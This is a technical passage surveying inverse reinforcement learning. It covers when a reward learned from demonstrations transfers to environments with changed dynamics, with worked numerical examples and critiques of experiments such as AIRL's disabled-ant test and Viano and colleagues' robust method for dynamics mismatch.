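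The rank condition holds for any positive β, but the exact negative of the true reward makes the first expert optimal and the second nearly optimal, so a method working from a finite sample could easily return the negated reward. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 stays there in 66 percent of its choices, while an agent with the negated reward stays in 36 percent. The first environment alone also links both states and satisfies the rank condition on P − I, so neither check would have revealed the problem.

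Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank by an angle. The shaping functions under each set of dynamics form a subspace of the space of rewards, and data from one expert place the true reward somewhere near a copy of that subspace. With two experts the reward must lie near both copies. If the subspaces meet at a wide angle the overlap is small, and if they are almost parallel it is long and thin. All such subspaces share the constants, so the smallest angle is always zero and the second, θ₂, is the one that matters. Their Theorem 3.10 says that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the policy it gives in any environment is within

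ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

of optimal for the true reward, where η and σ measure the curvature of the entropy bonus and of the problem's dual.

With Shannon entropy, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/(λ(1−γ))), where R is the largest reward. For R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 500 million, and the bound has other large factors too. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical guarantee at that setting, but the dependence on the angle θ₂ did appear in experiments. A reward learned on two windy grids, with winds from different directions, transferred better to a grid with a third wind direction and to one with permuted actions as the wind grew stronger and θ₂ increased.

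For a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 3.11 bounds the loss by a term for estimation error and a term proportional to D² sin²(θ_max), where D is the diameter of the set of allowed rewards and θ_max is the largest angle between the old and new subspaces. A small change in the dynamics thus causes only a small loss. Skalse and Abate find small changes as dangerous as large ones, but they make different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow only rewards r(s,a) of bounded size, which excludes redistribution and limits the amount of hidden shaping.

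Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the next environment, and they separate its loss in an unseen environment into two parts. One part falls as demonstrations accumulate. The other remains however much data is collected, because it depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. They tested learners on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten environments of varying similarity. The worst loss was 0.244 for a learner that stayed in one training environment, 0.196 for one that cycled through all ten and 0.126 for one that chose actively from the start. In maze tasks, the active learner often picked mazes that nobody could solve. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the cells it can reach are equally rewarding.

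### Which guarantees need the expert's actions

All the results for several environments assume recorded actions, but they use them in different ways.

| Result | Reward it covers | What it takes from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Theorem 5.1 | r(s) | the policy, which the state occupancy determines |
| Rolland and colleagues | r(s,a) | log π(a\|s) in every environment |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | r(s,a), bounded | the average of each candidate reward over the demonstrations |
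| Villin and colleagues | linear in known features | the average of the features |

The last two need actions only if the reward or its features depend on them. Rolland and colleagues' system needs the action probabilities, which can be recovered from successive pairs of states when the rows of every Pₛ are linearly independent. Otherwise, the pairs determine only sums of these probabilities.

Records from more environments can make up for the missing actions. In the running example, adding a record of states from the version with b diverted still left three of the five reward dimensions free, one more than two records with actions would leave. A third record, with a diverted to state 2 and b restored, removes that extra dimension. Each record gives the odds of going to state 1, which depend on k = exp((r(1) − r(2))/2) and on the two ratios between how attractive the three roads are in themselves.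 The three records therefore give three equations in three unknowns, and these have exactly one solution.

A second log also tests the assumption that the reward depends only on state. If the driver likes road a for itself, a state-only fit to the original log gives r(1) − r(2) = 1.39. After a is rerouted, only 10 percent of his trips reach state 1, and the same fit to the new log gives −3.01, so no single state-only reward explains both logs.

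## Experiments that reuse a learned reward in a changed environment

The theorems on transfer assume that the true reward depends only on the state, that the expert is entropy-regularised and that the demonstrations are unlimited. Experiments with neural networks and simulated robots only roughly meet these assumptions, so they test whether the theory holds in practice.

In most of these experiments, researchers train an expert on a known reward in a source environment and record demonstrations. An algorithm infers a reward from the demonstrations without seeing the true one. The researchers then freeze the inferred reward, train a new policy on it in a target environment with different dynamics, and score that policy by the true reward. They compare this score with two others. The first comes from a policy learned by imitation in the source and run unchanged in the target, which shows how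 well a policy does without a reward. The second comes from training on the true reward in the target, which shows how well a given learning algorithm does with a perfect reward.

### AIRL's three tests

Fu and colleagues ran three such tests. All the demonstrations contained actions, which AIRL's classifier needs.

In the random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL had learned one reward on states and another on states and actions. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best entropy-regularised policy for each reward. The policy for the state-only reward did as well as the policy for the true reward, but the policy for the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

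After the transitions are randomly redrawn, an unrestricted AIRL reward makes the agent repeat the expert's old choices, which are unrelated to where the actions now lead.

In the maze test, a point mass had to reach a goal in two dimensions. It had to go left around a wall in the environment where the reward was learned, and right in the changed environment. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. State-action rewards encouraged the agent to take the old route, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy, run unchanged, scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose classifier judges whole trajectories, scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one. These scores are weak evidence about transfer because GAN-GCL did badly even when the environment stayed the same.

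Theorem 5.1 does not fully explain AIRL's success in the maze. It assumes we know the expert's policy in every state, but in the demonstrations the expert only went around the left side of the wall. The reward on the right side had to come from the learner's own exploration and from how the network generalised.

The last test used the ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forwards. To change the environment, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. With AIRL's state-only reward, the damaged ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. The damaged ant earned 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the learning algorithm used in all the robot tests. All the other methods failed to move the ant forward. GAIL's policy was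 nearly optimal on the undamaged ant but earned −58.8 on the damaged one.

AIRL's reward closed about half the gap between copying the policy and training on the true reward. The rest of the gap could come from errors in the learned reward or from the learning algorithm getting stuck. The published returns are not enough to tell which, but one could use the learned reward to score the policy trained on the true reward. If that policy scored higher than the one trained on AIRL's reward, the learning algorithm had failed to find the best behaviour for the learned reward.

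Restricting the reward to states also lowered AIRL's returns in the source environment. With 50 demonstrations, its return on HalfCheetah was 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811 for the expert. On the ant, the returns were 1,239 and 1,089.

### The disabled ant without recorded actions

Ni and colleagues repeated the ant test with f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL, which both learned a reward on states and do not need the expert's actions. They used SAC in both the source and target environments. They could not reproduce AIRL's result, so they copied its score from Fu and colleagues. They also copied GAIL's score, but the −29.9 they print is GAIL's score in the maze, so the table uses its ant score instead.

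| What the disabled ant learned from or copied | Expert's actions needed? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | no demonstrations | 315.5 |
| MaxEnt IRL, reward on states | no | 145.5 |
| f-IRL, reward on states | no | 141.1 |
| AIRL, reward on states | yes | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states | yes | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | yes | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | yes | −58.8 |

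The top three learned rewards are too close to rank, especially since they come from two different studies. But two methods that learned without actions did as well as AIRL did with actions. MaxEnt IRL also did as well as f-IRL, so matching state occupancy is not essential for transfer.

Ni and colleagues also report a return of 232.5 for f-IRL with up to 50 expert trajectories, and conclude that more data lets it beat the baselines by a large margin. However, the 232.5 is from the best run, while AIRL's 130.3 is an average. It is also unclear whether the 141.1 result used 16 or 32 trajectories, because they report both numbers.

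Retraining in the unchanged environment provides a control. New policies trained there on f-IRL's reward for the ant earned 0.82 of the expert's return. AIRL's reward, tested this way only on HalfCheetah, gave −0.03. On the disabled ant, f-IRL's return of 141.1 is 0.45 of the 315.5 earned with the true reward. The drop from 0.82 to 0.45 suggests that changing the dynamics lowers the return more than retraining does, although the two ants differ slightly and the 315.5 came from TRPO.

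In another experiment, Ni and colleagues changed the task and kept the dynamics. Instead of using demonstrations, they specified a uniform density over a square room, and f-IRL learned a reward that grew with distance from the agent's starting corner. They then used this reward as a shaping potential in a task that gave a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and 0.1 for reaching either of the other two. SAC alone always converged to one of the small rewards, but with the potential added it earned more over a wide range of settings. Shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged, so this experiment tests whether the learned reward helps exploration and could not have revealed an error in that reward.

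### Why AIRL's reward often fails to transfer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite three attempts, by Arnob (2020), Xu and colleagues (2022) and Hoshino and colleagues (2022), in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly even with SAC in place of TRPO. Critics blamed the linking condition or the proof, but Zhang, Zhou and Zhou blame the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm.

They distinguish on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data that the current policy collects, from off-policy algorithms, which also reuse older data. They recommend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is on-policy, for learning the reward in the source, and SAC, which is off-policy, for training the new policy in the target. Their demonstrations contained actions. They tested five pairs of environments with five runs each:

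| Source | Target |
|---|---|
| Maze with the opening on the right | Maze with the opening on the left |
| Maze with the opening on the right | More complicated maze |
| Maze with two barriers | The same more complicated maze |
| Ant | Ant with two disabled legs |
| Ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

One experiment compared all four combinations of PPO and SAC in the source and target environments. PPO in the source followed by SAC in the target came close to SAC trained on the true reward in all five pairs of environments. PPO in both also did well in the first pair. Both combinations with SAC in the source did poorly. In the more complicated maze, it made little difference which source the reward came from.

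PPO followed by PPO and PPO followed by SAC use the same kind of reward, so the difference between their results comes from training in the target environment. This supports the suspicion that AIRL fell short on the disabled ant in 2017 partly because optimisation failed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the same five tests and also checked whether success depended on when they stopped learning the reward. Rewards from six points late in training all transferred well.

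Zhang, Zhou and Zhou's explanation for SAC's failure in the source is less convincing. They argue that an off-policy algorithm must weight old data by the ratio of the current policy's action probabilities to the old policy's, and that this ratio makes the updates noisy. But SAC does not use this ratio, because it draws the next action from the current policy when it computes its targets. Their variance formula therefore does not apply to it.

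Using SAC in the source environment does not prevent transfer in general either, since f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL both used it. The problem may be that combining SAC with AIRL's reward counts the entropy bonus twice. The reward, f − log π(a|s), already contains an entropy bonus of weight 1, and when Zhang, Liu and colleagues train SAC on it, SAC adds its own bonus of weight α. In the running example with α = 1 and an expert with p = 0.8, the learner would settle at p = 0.75, and AIRL would recover r(1) − r(2) = 1.66 instead of 1.39. This error is modest, so the double counting may be only part of the explanation.

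The two groups also disagree about whether AIRL with SAC can imitate an expert. It failed in Ni and colleagues' benchmarks, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues came close to expert performance on four simulated robots by updating the policy several times for each classifier update. Their rewards still transferred poorly, so good imitation in the source environment does not show that a reward will transfer.

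### Tests from 2025 and 2026 without recorded actions

MPAIL, the planning method of Han and colleagues, learns from states alone. Its test on a small real car is a kind of transfer test, because the method learned in simulation. AIRL did not learn any meaningful behaviour even in simulation.

The true reward is unknown here, so each method is scored by the car's distance from the demonstrated path. MPAIL had the lowest score. A low score shows that the car copied the path, but not that the learned reward would be right for another path.

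MPAIL's simulated test changed only the cars' starting states, placing them far from the expert's path, and kept the dynamics the same. MPAIL reuses its learned value function in the test along with the reward. Its planning horizon is at most three metres, and the goal could be up to 15 times as far away, so the value function had to supply most of the guidance. That function depends on the training dynamics, and the test cannot show whether the reward alone would have been enough.

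Han and colleagues repeated the test with a version of the planner that learned its model of the car's dynamics during training, so that it had no more information than GAIL. It still reached the goal from more places than GAIL's policy, though by longer routes, so the planner's advantage did not come only from having a model in advance. A policy trained to copy the expert's recorded actions also did poorly far from the demonstrations.

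Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained a successor, MPAIL2, directly on a real robot using only observations of the task. It learned to pick up and place an object with 82 percent success in under 40 minutes. With the same amounts of interaction and demonstration, ordinary reinforcement learning with a given reward reached 0 percent, and copying the expert's actions reached 12 percent. The researchers also report that learning one manipulation task helped the robot learn another. But the task changed rather than the dynamics, and the robot kept learning, so this result does not show whether a fixed reward still works under new dynamics.

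### What these designs leave untested

| Test | Actions in the demonstrations? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, random environments | yes | all transition probabilities |
| AIRL, maze | yes | position of the wall |
| AIRL, ant | yes | two legs disabled |
| f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL, ant | no | two legs disabled |
| f-IRL, square room | no demonstrations | the task |
| PPO and SAC hybrid, five pairs | yes | maze layout or ant's legs |
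| MPAIL, simulated car | no | starting positions |
| MPAIL, real car | no | simulation to real car |
| MPAIL2, robot manipulation | no | the task |

Of the tests in the table, only the disabled ant test uses demonstrations without actions, keeps the learned reward frozen, changes the dynamics and scores performance by the true reward.

The true rewards also favour state-only methods. The maze reward depends mainly on the agent's position and the ant reward mainly on its forward speed, both of which are part of the state, so a state-only reward is nearly the right kind by design. None of these tests includes an expert like the driver who likes road a for itself. Except in the car and manipulation tasks, the experts were artificial agents optimised for the true reward, so they fitted the assumed model of the expert much better than people do.

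Testing on only a few target environments can also make a method look better than it is. Villin and colleagues tested on 1,000 unseen environments, using demonstrations with actions and a reward that could depend on both states and actions. The table shows each method's largest loss for each of two collections of ten training environments. The environments in one collection all differed strongly from one another, while those in the other differed to varying degrees.

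| Method | All strongly different | Differences varied |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from all ten in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |

By this worst-case measure, a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert. Copying could not have done better in the maze and ant tests, because the researchers chose changes that made it fail. The result does not contradict AIRL's success with state-only rewards, because Villin and colleagues did not restrict the reward to states.

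Adding more targets does not help if they all change the environment in the same way. In the running example, a learned reward that is too high by 10 at the depot produces the same behaviour as the true reward no matter how the three roads between states 1 and 2 are rerouted, so every such target would give a perfect score. A single target in which the driver can wait at the depot would reveal the error.

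## When the expert's dynamics are unknown or differ from the learner's

Most results so far assume that we know the expert's dynamics or that the learner can act in the expert's environment, but neither is true if all we have is a video of someone else's robot.

### Without dynamics, a record of states excludes no reward

If both the actions and the dynamics are unknown, even an unlimited record of successive states is consistent with every reward. For each visited state s, the record gives the probability m(s') of each next state s'. An environment with a single action in each state, which leads to s' with probability m(s'), would produce the same record. It has only one policy, so every reward fits the behaviour, as in the earlier one-action examples, whether the expert is exactly optimal or entropy-regularised.

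In the running example with p = 0.8, the expert could be a passenger with no control over a car that goes to state 1 on four trips in five, and the passenger may hate state 1. A longer log does not rule this out, and neither does assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Logs from several environments do not rule it out either, because the expert may have had only one available action in each. A record of states is evidence about the reward only if we assume something about what else the expert could have done.

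### The effect of the assumed action set

The conclusion depends on how many alternatives we assume. Suppose n₁ actions lead from the depot to state 1 and n₂ lead to state 2. For an entropy-regularised driver with a state-only reward and γ = 1/2,

p/(1−p) = (n₁/n₂) exp((r(1) − r(2))/(2λ)).

With λ = 1, p = 0.8 and one road to state 2, the log gives r(1) − r(2) = 2 ln(4/n₁).

| Assumed roads to state 1 | Inferred r(1) − r(2) |
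|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ln 4 = 2.77 |
| 2 | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 ln 2 = −1.39 |

Every row fits the log perfectly. With eight roads to state 1, a driver choosing at random would go there on 89 percent of trips, so going there on 80 percent suggests a slight dislike of it. Assuming the wrong number of roads also leads to wrong predictions. An analyst who assumes one road infers a reward of 2.77, and an agent that optimises this reward on the real map, which has two roads to state 1, goes there on 89 percent of trips instead of 80.

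Continuous actions raise the same problem, because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on which variable represents the action. An expert who chooses uniformly among throttle positions does not choose uniformly among torques if torque varies nonlinearly with throttle position. An analyst who models the actions as torques would infer a preference the expert does not have.

Duplicate actions don't affect an exactly optimal expert's behavior, but missing ones can. If such an expert always drives to state 1, we can infer that r(1) is at least r(2) only if the road to state 2 was open.

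### Dynamics from the learner's own experience

Most occupancy-matching algorithms get the dynamics by letting the learner act because, as Gavenski and colleagues note, the expert's observations alone cannot yield the transition function. Offline methods instead use a second dataset that includes actions. Both approaches assume that the expert had the same actions as the learner, with the same effects.

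In behavioural cloning from observation, the learner explores and trains a model of its own inverse dynamics. It uses this model to infer the missing action for each of the expert's transitions, then trains a policy to copy the inferred actions.

The labels depend on how the learner explored. Suppose the learner in the running example takes road a three times as often as road b. The model then attributes three quarters of the expert's trips to state 1 to road a. If the expert has p = 0.8, the cloned policy takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. This policy matches p, but its split between a and b comes from the learner's exploration. Exploring again with the new policy and retraining the model gives the same split.

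Repeating the exploration and training helps when outcomes are noisy. Suppose "left" and "right" each go the intended way nine times in ten, and the expert always chooses left. After the learner explores both actions equally, the model labels only 82 percent of the expert's moves as left. If the learner adopts these proportions as its policy, explores with it and retrains the model, the figure rises to 91 percent, and it approaches 100 with further rounds. This procedure is the expectation-maximisation algorithm for the weights of a mixture. It finds the expert's policy whenever the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent.

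For these methods, it is enough that only one action can produce each transition, which is Yang and colleagues' condition. Gavenski and colleagues say that the methods assume an injective transition function, in which no two state-action pairs lead to the same state, but this is stricter than necessary. States 1 and 2 both lead back to the depot, for example, which breaks injectivity but creates no ambiguity about the action. When two actions do produce the same transition, Gavenski and colleagues observe that the learner tends to favour one even if both are viable.

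### Action models learned from video

*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists latent learning among the main ways to train robots' low-level control. One form of it learns "latent actions", which are codes for what happened between two video frames. One network produces a short code from both frames, and a second predicts the later frame from only the earlier frame and the code. Because the code is short, it must mainly represent what changed.

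Such a code describes outcomes, so using one implicitly assumes an action set. In the running example, two codes are enough, one for each destination. If we treat them as the driver's actions, we assume that one road leads to each destination, and the inferred difference is 2.77.

The codes can also reflect chance rather than the driver's choices. If the depot had a single action with a random outcome, the model would still need two codes to predict the next frame, and the driver would seem to prefer state 1. To turn the codes into motor commands, a robot needs at least some data labeled with its own actions.

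### Structural assumptions from economics

In economics, Hu and Xin prove that states alone can reveal both the dynamics and the choice probabilities under certain conditions. Their basic result covers a yes-or-no choice, such as making an effort or not, and a continuous state. It requires the following:

- The next state depends only on the current state and the choice, by a rule that does not change over time.
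- The choice shifts the average next state but not the random variation around it. From a given state, the next state is m₁ + η with effort and m₀ + η without, and the noise η has the same distribution in both cases.
- We know which choice leads to higher outcomes, so that m₁ > m₀.
- The average next state, starting from the same current state, differs between two dates.

The last condition usually holds when there is a deadline, because the incentive to make an effort changes as the deadline approaches. The condition fails in the one-action environment, because fixed dynamics would give the same next-state distribution at every date.

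Let q be the probability of effort at some date, and let μ and ν be the mean and variance of the next state. Then μ = q m₁ + (1−q) m₀ and

ν = (m₁ + m₀)μ − m₁m₀ − μ² + var(η).

Subtracting this equation at one date from the same equation at another removes m₁m₀ and var(η), which leaves an equation for m₁ + m₀. The third moments give m₁m₀ in a similar way, and the sum and product determine m₁ and m₀.

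For example, suppose the means at two dates are 0.8 and 0.5, the variances are 1.16 and 1.25, and the third central moments are −0.096 and 0. The difference in variances gives −0.09 = 0.3(m₁ + m₀) − 0.39, so m₁ + m₀ = 1. The third moments then give m₁m₀ = 0. Effort therefore moves the average next state from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of effort at the two dates are 0.8 and 0.5.

Once the choice probabilities and dynamics are available, the reward can include a cost of effort, even though the data contain no actions. Hu and Xin tested this on 10,000 simulated agents over ten periods. The true reward was 0.8 per unit of the state, minus 0.3 for making an effort. Across four versions of the dynamics, the average estimates were between 0.84 and 0.88 for the state coefficient and between 0.33 and 0.35 for the effort cost. In the simplest version, the error in the state coefficient was almost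 five times the spread between simulated datasets, so the estimator was biased.

They then applied the method to 142 US governors in their final terms between 1950 and 2000, using the logarithm of state spending per head as the state variable. They estimated that the probability of shirking was 31 percent higher in the last year of the term than in the first. This estimate assumes that effort affects spending in the same way throughout a term. If something else changed spending late in the term, the method would attribute the change to effort.

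Without a deadline, the choice probabilities do not change over time. Hu and Xin then require a variable that affects the agent's choices but not the dynamics. For the driver, this could be a holiday that changes where he wants to go but not where the roads lead.

Discrete states are harder, because a choice can change the whole shape of the next-state distribution. Hu and Xin show that one discrete state variable is generally not enough to determine the choices and dynamics. Two are enough if they evolve independently given the choice, if each is informative enough to distinguish all the choices, and if we know which outcomes each choice makes more likely. The driver's log has only one discrete variable, and adding a second would not satisfy these conditions for roads a and b, because both roads lead to state 1. A 2020 revision by Hu and Xin also covers records that are missing only some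 of the choices.

### Why state-action occupancies rarely match

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the learner knows its own dynamics but the expert's are different. The two environments share their states, actions, starting distribution, discount factor and true reward, which depends only on the state. The learner receives the expert's state occupancy but never sees the expert's environment. It looks for the most random policy in its own environment that has the same state occupancy.

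Viano and colleagues explain that the learner should not try to match the expert's state-action occupancy because an exact match is impossible when their dynamics differ. Dividing the state-action occupancy d(s,a) by the state occupancy ρ(s) gives the policy, so equal state-action occupancies would mean that the learner and the expert have the same policy. They argue that one policy cannot produce the same state occupancy under different dynamics.

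The last step is not always true. By the flow constraints, the learner can reproduce the expert's occupancy d_E exactly when

Σ d_E(s,a) (P_L(s'|s,a) − P_E(s'|s,a)) = 0 for every s', with the sum over all s and a,

where P_L and P_E are the learner's and the expert's dynamics. This holds if the dynamics differ only at actions that the expert never takes. It also holds if the differences cancel, as when an expert takes roads a and c equally often and the learner's map swaps their destinations. For most differences in dynamics, though, the condition fails.

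State occupancies are easier to match because the learner can reach the same states with different actions. If road a leads to state 2 on the learner's map, copying an expert who takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives p = 0.4, as before. A learner that matches the expert's states takes b on 80 percent of trips and gets p = 0.8.

Viano and colleagues' Theorem 2 is meant to give the exact condition under which such a policy exists. It expresses the flow constraints as linear equations in the learner's action probabilities and compares the ranks of two matrices to check whether the equations have a solution. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because the solution may include negative probabilities. For example, suppose the learner's roads a and b reach state 1 only 70 percent of the time and otherwise end in state 2. To match an expert with p = 0.8, the learner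 would have to take a or b with probability 8/7 and c with probability −1/7, yet the rank test is still satisfied.

They also offer a simpler sufficient condition, that the matrix of the equations has full rank, but it can never hold because the probabilities of all next states add up to 1, which makes the rows of the matrix linearly dependent. A linear programme that requires non-negative probabilities gives the correct test.

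### What matching the expert's states costs

A learner that matches the expert's state occupancy also matches its return, including any loss due to the expert's worse dynamics. Viano and colleagues compare this learner with one that had an expert in its own environment. Their Theorem 1 bounds the difference in return by

γ R D/(1−γ)²,

where R is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest value of Σ |P_L(s'|s,a) − P_E(s'|s,a)| over all states and actions. The proof uses the fact that both learners earn exactly what their experts earn. The difference between them is therefore the difference between the best returns in the two environments.

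Suppose the expert's roads a and b are icy and end in state 2 on 30 percent of trips, while the learner's roads are dry. The true reward is 1 in state 1. The expert always takes a and has p = 0.7. A learner that matches this occupancy deliberately goes to state 2 on 30 percent of trips, although it could always reach state 1. This lowers its return by 0.2. Here D is 0.6 and the bound is 1.2, more than the highest possible return of 0.67.

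Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, based on an example with R = 1 in which the loss is γD/(1−γ). The loss does grow in proportion to D, but it is only 1−γ times the bound, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is 100 times the loss.

The inferred reward is also wrong. With λ = 1, a learner that assumes dry roads infers r(1) − r(2) = 2 ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.31 from a driver who never chooses state 2. If ice causes half the trips to end in state 2, p = 0.5 and the inferred difference is −1.39, so an agent that optimised this reward without an entropy bonus would always go to state 2. The inferred difference becomes negative when ice diverts more than a third of the trips, because p then falls below the 2/3 that random choices would give on dry roads.

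### Training against an opponent

Viano and colleagues' robust method attributes some of the expert's behaviour to bad luck. At each step, the learner's action takes effect with probability α. Otherwise an opponent chooses the action, and it picks the one that is worst for the current reward. The method repeats three steps:

1. It computes the state occupancy that the learner and the opponent produce together.
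2. It raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than this mixture does, and lowers the reward of the others.
3. It solves the game between the learner and the opponent for the new reward, with an entropy bonus for the learner only.

After training, the learner acts alone. For the icy roads with α = 0.7, the opponent takes c whenever it is in control, so the mixture can match p = 0.7 only if the learner always takes a or b. This policy always reaches state 1 on dry roads. Viano and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives a similar example, in which the right α removes the loss completely. In the proof, the opponent steers towards the state that the expert visited less, which is the worse state only if the expert's good action fails less than half the time.

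The method assumes that the expert had worse luck than the learner will have. A driver on dry roads who likes state 2 enough to go there on 30 percent of trips leaves the same log. With α = 0.7, the method would send the learner to state 1 every time, against that driver's preferences. The right value of α depends on D, which can't be determined from the log. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1−α to about half of a rough estimate of D.

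The robust method has a weaker general guarantee than ordinary matching. When an exact match is possible, its bound is (R/(1−γ)²)(γD + 2(1−α)), where the opponent adds the 2(1−α) term. The main support for the method is therefore experimental.

The experiments used four grid worlds and a grid with a nonlinear reward based on distances to objects. In each environment, a jump to a random cell replaced the agent's move with some probability, which ranged from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner. As the expert's noise increased, the return of ordinary matching fell, while the robust method stayed close to an agent trained on the true reward. When the expert had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse. It also did better than its non-robust counterpart in a continuous grid, averaged over five runs.

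The main comparison shows the robust method with its best-performing α. Choosing α this way requires the true reward, so the advantage will probably be smaller in practice. Viano and colleagues report that too little opposition leads to the same decline in performance as ordinary matching, while too much reduces performance only slightly.

### When the learner cannot reach the expert's occupancy

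If no learner policy has the expert's state occupancy, the matching problem has no solution. Suppose the expert has p = 0.8, but the learner's roads are icy and it can reach at most 0.7. A method that raises the reward of under-visited states will raise r(1) for as long as training continues. The learner's behaviour is still sensible, because it ends up always taking a or b, but the size of the reward depends only on when training stopped.

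With more states, the result depends on how the algorithm measures the mismatch. For example, suppose the expert is a fast robot that moves from cell 0 to cell 2 to cell 4 and stays there, while the learner can move only one cell per step. With γ = 1/2, the expert's occupancy is 1/2 in cell 0 and 1/4 in each of cells 2 and 4. The table compares a learner that never moves with one that walks straight to cell 4.

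| Mismatch between the learner's ρ and the expert's ρ_E | Never moves | Walks to cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(ρ‖ρ_E) | 0.69 | infinite |
| KL(ρ_E‖ρ) | infinite | 0.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The first divergence is infinite for any learner that enters a cell the expert skipped, so minimising it keeps the slow robot at the start. Minimising either of the other two favours walking.

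Matching pairs of states is harder still. The only transition the two robots share is staying in cell 4. A perfect classifier in GAIfO would identify all of the slow robot's other moves as the learner's and give them zero reward, so the robot would get no guidance until it reached the goal. Burnwal and colleagues note that algorithms for experts with different dynamics therefore match the distribution of single states instead of following the exact trajectory.

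Viano and colleagues also give a bound for the robust method when an exact match is impossible. The bound includes a term for the difference between the expert's policy and the learner's. This term can be large even for a good learner, because different dynamics often require different actions.

Another response is to replace the expert's record with one the learner can reproduce. Viano and colleagues place *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, by Gangwani and Peng (2020), among methods that align the two models. They also credit it with observing that reaching the same goal under different dynamics may require different actions. A learner can keep those of its own trajectories whose states are closest to the expert's, then imitate them using the actions it already knows.

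For the slow robot, the best such trajectory visits cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. A reward fitted to this trajectory explains the learner's best attempt rather than the expert's preferences, so it may reward cells 1 and 3, which the expert never visited.

If we know the expert's dynamics, we don't need matching, because we can infer a reward and then optimise it under the learner's dynamics. For example, if we know that the fast robot can move two cells per step, we can infer a reward that is highest in cell 4, and the slow robot will walk there. Viano and colleagues cite earlier methods that estimate the expert's dynamics from the demonstrations or from additional information. They note that some error always remains and suggest adding their robust method to reduce its effect.

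Without such information, one can fit a reward in any simulated environment where the expert's state occupancy is attainable. Viano and colleagues point out that different simulators give different rewards, which cannot be compared when the expert's environment is unknown. The record can sometimes rule out a simulator, since a robot that moves one cell per step cannot produce the transition from cell 0 to cell 2. But the driver's log with p = 0.7 fits both dry and icy roads.
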